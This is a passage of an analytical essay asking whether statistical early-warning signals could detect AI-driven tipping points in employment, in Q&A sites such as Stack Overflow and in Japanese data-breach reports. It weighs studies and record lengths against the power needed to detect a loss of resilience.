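The closest thing to a running warning system is a dashboard from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It sorts more than 730 occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could affect, then tracks employment in each group by workers' age. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes the sample as 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

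Over the 41 months to April 2026, the difference was modest for workers of all ages together, with employment growing by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and by 2.0% in the least exposed. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 3.8% a year in exposed occupations and rose by 2.0% a year in the least exposed, which left the exposed group about 18% behind by the end of the period. The dashboard extends *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. The paper found a 16% relative fall in employment for this age group in the most exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms.

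The "canaries" are young workers, whose employment might fall before that of older workers. This is a reasonable idea, but it differs from an early-warning signal in the sense of critical slowing down, because the fall in young people's employment is already part of the change. To look for slowing down, an analyst would have to test whether employment now takes longer to return to its trend after a disturbance, such as a temporary hiring freeze.

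The sample would make that question hard to answer. It includes only firms with continuous records over a five-year period that moves forward each month. Firms that open or close during the period drop out, although a regime shift might show up among them first. The set of firms also changes as the period moves, which can create a false signal, just as a change of instrument can.

The Iceberg Index (Chopra and others, 2025) measures exposure to AI rather than employment. It uses a simulation of 151 million American workers and a catalogue of skills and AI tools to estimate how much of the work AI could technically do. The estimate is 11.7% of total wages, compared with 2.2% for the computing and technology jobs where adoption is already visible. The index does not forecast job losses. In tipping-point terms, it is a rough measure of the driver. It does not measure how quickly occupations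 recover from disturbances, which could differ greatly between two occupations with the same score.

Stanford also tracks 12 broad indicators of explosive economic growth driven by AI. In May 2026 it found no evidence of such growth in seven of them, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. One of the two was capital's share of income, but its long rise began before modern AI, so it is weak evidence of an AI-driven transformation. A steady trend also gives no information about stability.

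### The dispute over what caused the fall

Some researchers doubt that AI caused the first job losses. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) estimated the risk of unemployment in each occupation from monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to 2025. The risk in the occupations most exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off in the quarters after it.

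The timing matches the rise in interest rates, which began eight months before ChatGPT appeared. When Frank and colleagues ignored interest rates, exposure to AI seemed to have a large and highly significant effect after the release. When they allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently from others, that effect was no longer significant and explained less than 0.1% of the variation. A Brookings review describes a similar result by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

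Unemployment claims are a poor measure for recent graduates, the group at the centre of the dispute, because those who have never had a job often can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also analysed more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that this gap also opened before ChatGPT's release.

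The two sides have since moved closer together. In a February 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that with their broadest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024. According to the Stanford dashboard, other factors probably caused the earlier declines. Researchers still dispute what happened after 2024. One study that Stanford cites found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't. But another found the same age pattern in Denmark whether or not firms encouraged AI use, and a third attributed the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

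The dispute also matters for early-warning signals because they can't show what caused a loss of stability, even when the loss is real. If someone had found slower recovery from shocks in exposed occupations in 2022, it would have looked like a warning about AI, although interest rates may have been the cause.

Frank and colleagues also explain why ChatGPT's release is a poor dividing line. AI's capability was improving before the release and continued to improve afterward, so that part of the driver changed gradually, while public awareness and use jumped. Employers may also hire according to what they expect AI to do later, in which case the relevant driver is their expectations, which nobody records.

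### Online discussion as a leading indicator

*Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (Cao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion of AI comes before changes in employment. The study counted discussions of language models on Reddit and in the news for 13 groups of occupations. It then used Granger tests to check whether past discussion improved predictions of job postings, net hiring, job tenure and length of unemployment, compared with predictions based only on each outcome's own past values.

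Discussion reportedly predicted changes one to seven months ahead. For example, changes in net hiring usually followed Reddit discussion by one to three months in fields such as business, computing and management. Adding discussion data also improved some forecasts for months not used to fit the model.

The record is too short to support much confidence. The formal tests cover June 2022 to June 2024, and the forecasting models were trained on only ten months of data at a time. A standard Granger test with a seven-month lag estimates 15 coefficients, but a 25-month record leaves only 18 usable observations. With 13 occupations, two sources, four outcomes and seven lags, there are also 728 possible tests, and about 36 would pass the 5% level by chance if no relationship existed. The lags are also unstable. In the account of education, job postings respond to Reddit discussion after about seven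 months in one passage and within one month in another.

Cao and colleagues started in June 2022 to avoid a break in job postings. They attribute the break mainly to interest rates and a correction in technology hiring. The choice was sensible, but it left them with one rise in discussion, around one product release, during one downturn in hiring. Discussion could have risen because people were already losing work. If workers and employers begin to act on such an indicator, their reactions will change its accuracy, as happens in financial markets.

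Like the Stanford dashboard, this method tracks levels, not recovery. It may still be useful, since a leading indicator doesn't need a tipping point to work. But evidence that it works would do little to show whether employment is losing stability.

### Crashing waves or rising tides

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied how quickly the driver, AI capability, changes. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a set of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", it gradually improves at almost everything.

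Researchers gave 41 language models about 12,000 examples of real work tasks that involve text, and asked people with experience in the relevant jobs to rate the results. The main measure was whether a manager would accept the work without edits. Success rates were fairly flat across task lengths. At an average success rate of 60%, a task that takes a person ten times as long lowered the rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. If AI abilities advanced in abrupt waves, success should drop steeply beyond a certain task length, and each new model should move that drop towards longer tasks.

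The length of tasks AI can complete at a given success rate can grow quickly even while its success rate on tasks of a given length rises gradually. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task at which a newer model matches an older one's success rate doubles every 2.7 months. But success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so each doubling corresponds to a gain of only about 2 percentage points. Success on tasks of a given length therefore rose by about 8 to 10 points a year.

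By this measure, AI capability, the driver, rose gradually. The enrichment paradox model instead measures capability by test scores, which jumped by half in one model generation, so whether the driver changes gradually depends partly on the measure. An average over thousands of tasks can also hide jumps on individual tasks. If AI suddenly mastered a different 9% of tasks each year, and task length had little to do with which ones, the average would rise smoothly and the curve across task lengths would stay flat, even though workers who do those tasks would see an abrupt change.

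A steady driver may also change too fast for the theory, which requires it to move slowly compared with the system's recovery. If AI's success rate rises by 9 percentage points a year, that may be slow enough for hiring in an occupation that recovers from shocks within two months. But if students take four years to respond to a change in job prospects, the success rate would rise by 36 points in the meantime.

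### Question-and-answer sites

The driver changed more suddenly for question-and-answer websites. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

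AI had been improving for years, but most Stack Overflow users gained a convenient substitute for the site almost overnight. Because this driver changed abruptly, there may have been no critical slowing down to detect.

The fall in activity on Stack Overflow doesn't by itself demonstrate a tipping point. A site could lose a quarter of its activity because users can now get a quarter of their questions answered more easily elsewhere. A tipping point is still plausible, because fewer experts means slower answers, and slower answers drive away more users. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found no similar decline in Reddit communities for programmers, and suggested that social ties kept people there. This comparison is a better clue to resilience than the size of Stack Overflow's fall, because similar communities responded differently to the same event.

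### Breach reports in Japan

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission counts the breaches of personal data that companies report after someone gains unauthorised access to their systems. 個人情報保護委員会's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), the commission's data sheet, gives these monthly figures:

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
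| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The rise in the daily rate of reports from June to September gave some warning, but the October increase was much larger than that trend suggested. The rate grew by a third from August to September. The same growth the next month would have given about 13 reports a day in October, but the actual rate was 52. Seven values are also far too few to estimate a change in autocorrelation.

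According to *Double Trouble* (2026), from Nippon.com, many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools, which are good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. The figures don't show how many. Reports of breaches clearly jumped, but the underlying cause may have built up gradually until AI tools became good enough for many attackers, or it may have changed suddenly when those attackers gained access to the tools.

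Part of the jump may also come from how companies report breaches. When a company stores data with a contractor, both may report the same incident, and one attack on a cloud provider can affect many clients. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on 13 November that caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each had filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October.

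Such clusters could produce a false warning signal. Suppose attackers succeed at random, ten times a month on average, and each attack affects one company. The monthly number of reports then has a variance of 10. If each attack instead hits a provider with five clients, the variance rises to 250, although the number of attacks is the same. To avoid this, analysts would need to count attacks separately from the companies they affect. The private survey reported in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* counts breaches at outside service providers separately. These stayed below 10 a month until the summer and reached 52 in November.

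### How long a record would have to be

Employment data are free of some of these problems, so they make a good test of what ordinary monitoring could detect. The following calculation uses assumed values for illustration.

Suppose employment in an exposed occupation fluctuates around its trend, and the monthly autocorrelation of those fluctuations rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A disturbance that used to shrink by half in one month would then take almost two, which would be a large loss of resilience.

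The standard error of an autocorrelation φ estimated from n measurements is about √((1 − φ²)/n). Splitting 48 months into two windows of 24 gives standard errors of 0.18 and 0.15. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.23, so the rise of 0.2 is only 0.9 standard errors. A test with a 5% false positive rate would detect it about 22% of the time.

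| Record | Measurements in each window | Rise in autocorrelation | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years, monthly | 24 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.9 |
| 4 years, weekly | 104 | 0.85 to 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 5 years, monthly, as in the Stanford sample | 30 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 2015 to October 2025, monthly, split at ChatGPT's release | 95 and 35 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 1.3 |
| 21 years, monthly | 126 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

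Weekly data help little because neighbouring weeks are nearly alike. The same loss of resilience raises the weekly autocorrelation only from 0.85 to 0.92. Even in a continuous record of the same four years, the change would be only about 1.1 standard errors. Detection depends much more on the length of the record relative to the recovery time than on the number of measurements.

The fourth row matches the period that Frank and colleagues studied. It gives the best result of any existing record, but its first window includes the pandemic, when unemployment rose and fell for reasons unrelated to AI. Those changes were large enough that they could dominate the estimate.

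Waiting 21 years would not solve the problem, because AI will change too much in that time. Frank and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task AI can complete with 50% reliability has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, it would double eight times within a 24-month window, a 256-fold increase. An autocorrelation computed over that window would mix the effects of very different AI systems. A shorter window would reduce this problem but make the estimate even less precise.

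### Comparing many occupations, regions or websites

Analysts could instead study many cases over the same few years. The Stanford data cover more than 730 occupations. If the disturbances to each occupation were independent, averaging the change in autocorrelation over six occupations would reach two standard errors.

But the same recessions, interest rates and holidays affect different occupations. If the monthly disturbances to any two occupations have a correlation of r, the errors in their estimated autocorrelations have a correlation of about r². Adding occupations then can't raise the result above about 0.87/r standard errors. If r is 0.6, the limit is about 1.5 standard errors, whether there are 100 occupations or 700.

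Comparing exposed occupations with unexposed ones could cancel out these shared disturbances. Ten of each might be enough in the example, provided both groups respond to the disturbances in the same way. The work by Frank and colleagues suggests that they don't, because interest rates affected exposed occupations differently. Interest rates also tend to stay high or low for long periods, so they could act as red noise that is stronger in exposed occupations and raise the autocorrelation there without any loss of stability. Analysts would have to remove the effect of interest rates first, and the result would depend on how well they did so.

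The choice of exposure score could also affect the result. The Brookings review notes that existing measures don't fully agree, and that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on actual use. Trying several scores and keeping the clearest result would create the same problem as choosing the window length that works best.

Researchers could compare regions that have the same occupations but different levels of AI use, to see whether employment recovers more slowly from local shocks, such as the closure of a large employer, where people use AI more. Frank and colleagues found that in a few states, including California, Washington and Alaska, the risk of unemployment in computing jobs rose after ChatGPT's release. But California and Washington also have many technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic, and in a state with a small population, like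 Alaska, a few dozen unemployment claims could change the figures.

Websites are probably the best place to start testing these signals. Stack Overflow belongs to a network of more than 150 question-and-answer sites, many with daily records from long before ChatGPT. Researchers could check whether the communities that later shrank had already been recovering from disturbances more slowly than those that survived. The surviving communities would provide real cases without a shift, which most studies of human societies lack, so researchers could estimate a false positive rate.

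Three problems would remain. ChatGPT reached all the sites at the same time, so their outcomes would all be responses to a single cause. Site rules also changed. Stack Overflow, for example, banned answers written by ChatGPT within days of the chatbot's release. Finally, as a site shrinks, chance makes up more of the variation in its daily counts, which lowers the measured autocorrelation and could hide real slowing. The Pueblo tree counts had the opposite problem.

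### Outages and bans as tests of recovery

Measuring recovery after a known disturbance can require much less data than measuring it from random fluctuations. Suppose an AI outage lowers a company's daily output by 10%, and half of the loss remains a day after the service returns. If the recovery rate later halves, 71% of the loss will remain after a day, which raises the remaining loss from 5% to 7.1% of normal output. If output ordinarily varies by 5% from day to day, detecting this change at two standard errors takes about 47 outages before recovery slows and 47 after. If output varies by 1%, two outages before and two after are enough.

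Researchers have already used outages to study the effects of AI. Cheng, Lin and Zhao, for example, found that share trading volume fell when ChatGPT was unavailable. Such a fall shows that people had been using the tool, but measuring how fast they recover would require following the same activity after each outage.

Outages differ in length, time of day and the number of services they affect, so a longer recovery might only reflect a worse outage. Output may also rise above normal afterwards as people catch up. People with access to several AI services can switch during an outage, so losses could shrink as access grows even if people are no better able to work without AI.

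Italy's data protection authority ordered the suspension of ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. The suspension lasted about four weeks, long enough for people to adapt. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by around half in the first two business days after the suspension began, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose.

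The recovery may have been quick because programmers returned to working without ChatGPT, which would suggest resilience, or because they regained access to it. The ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release, when few people could have lost skills by relying on it. A single ban gives only one recovery time, so it can't show whether recovery is slowing.

Outages and bans also have a more basic flaw as tests, which is that they temporarily remove the driver instead of disturbing the system while the driver stays the same. How quickly people return when the service comes back shows how firmly they have settled into using AI. In the enrichment paradox model, a society that already depends on AI would return quickly, so a fast recovery would be evidence that the shift had already happened.

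A company could separate these effects by switching off AI tools for randomly chosen teams on randomly chosen days. It would record how much the teams produce without AI and how quickly they return to normal afterwards. If their output without AI on similar tasks fell from one year to the next, while the output of teams that had never used AI did not, that would be evidence of lost skill. The company would have to prevent workers from using AI on their own phones during the test, or the test would have the same problem as Italy's ban.
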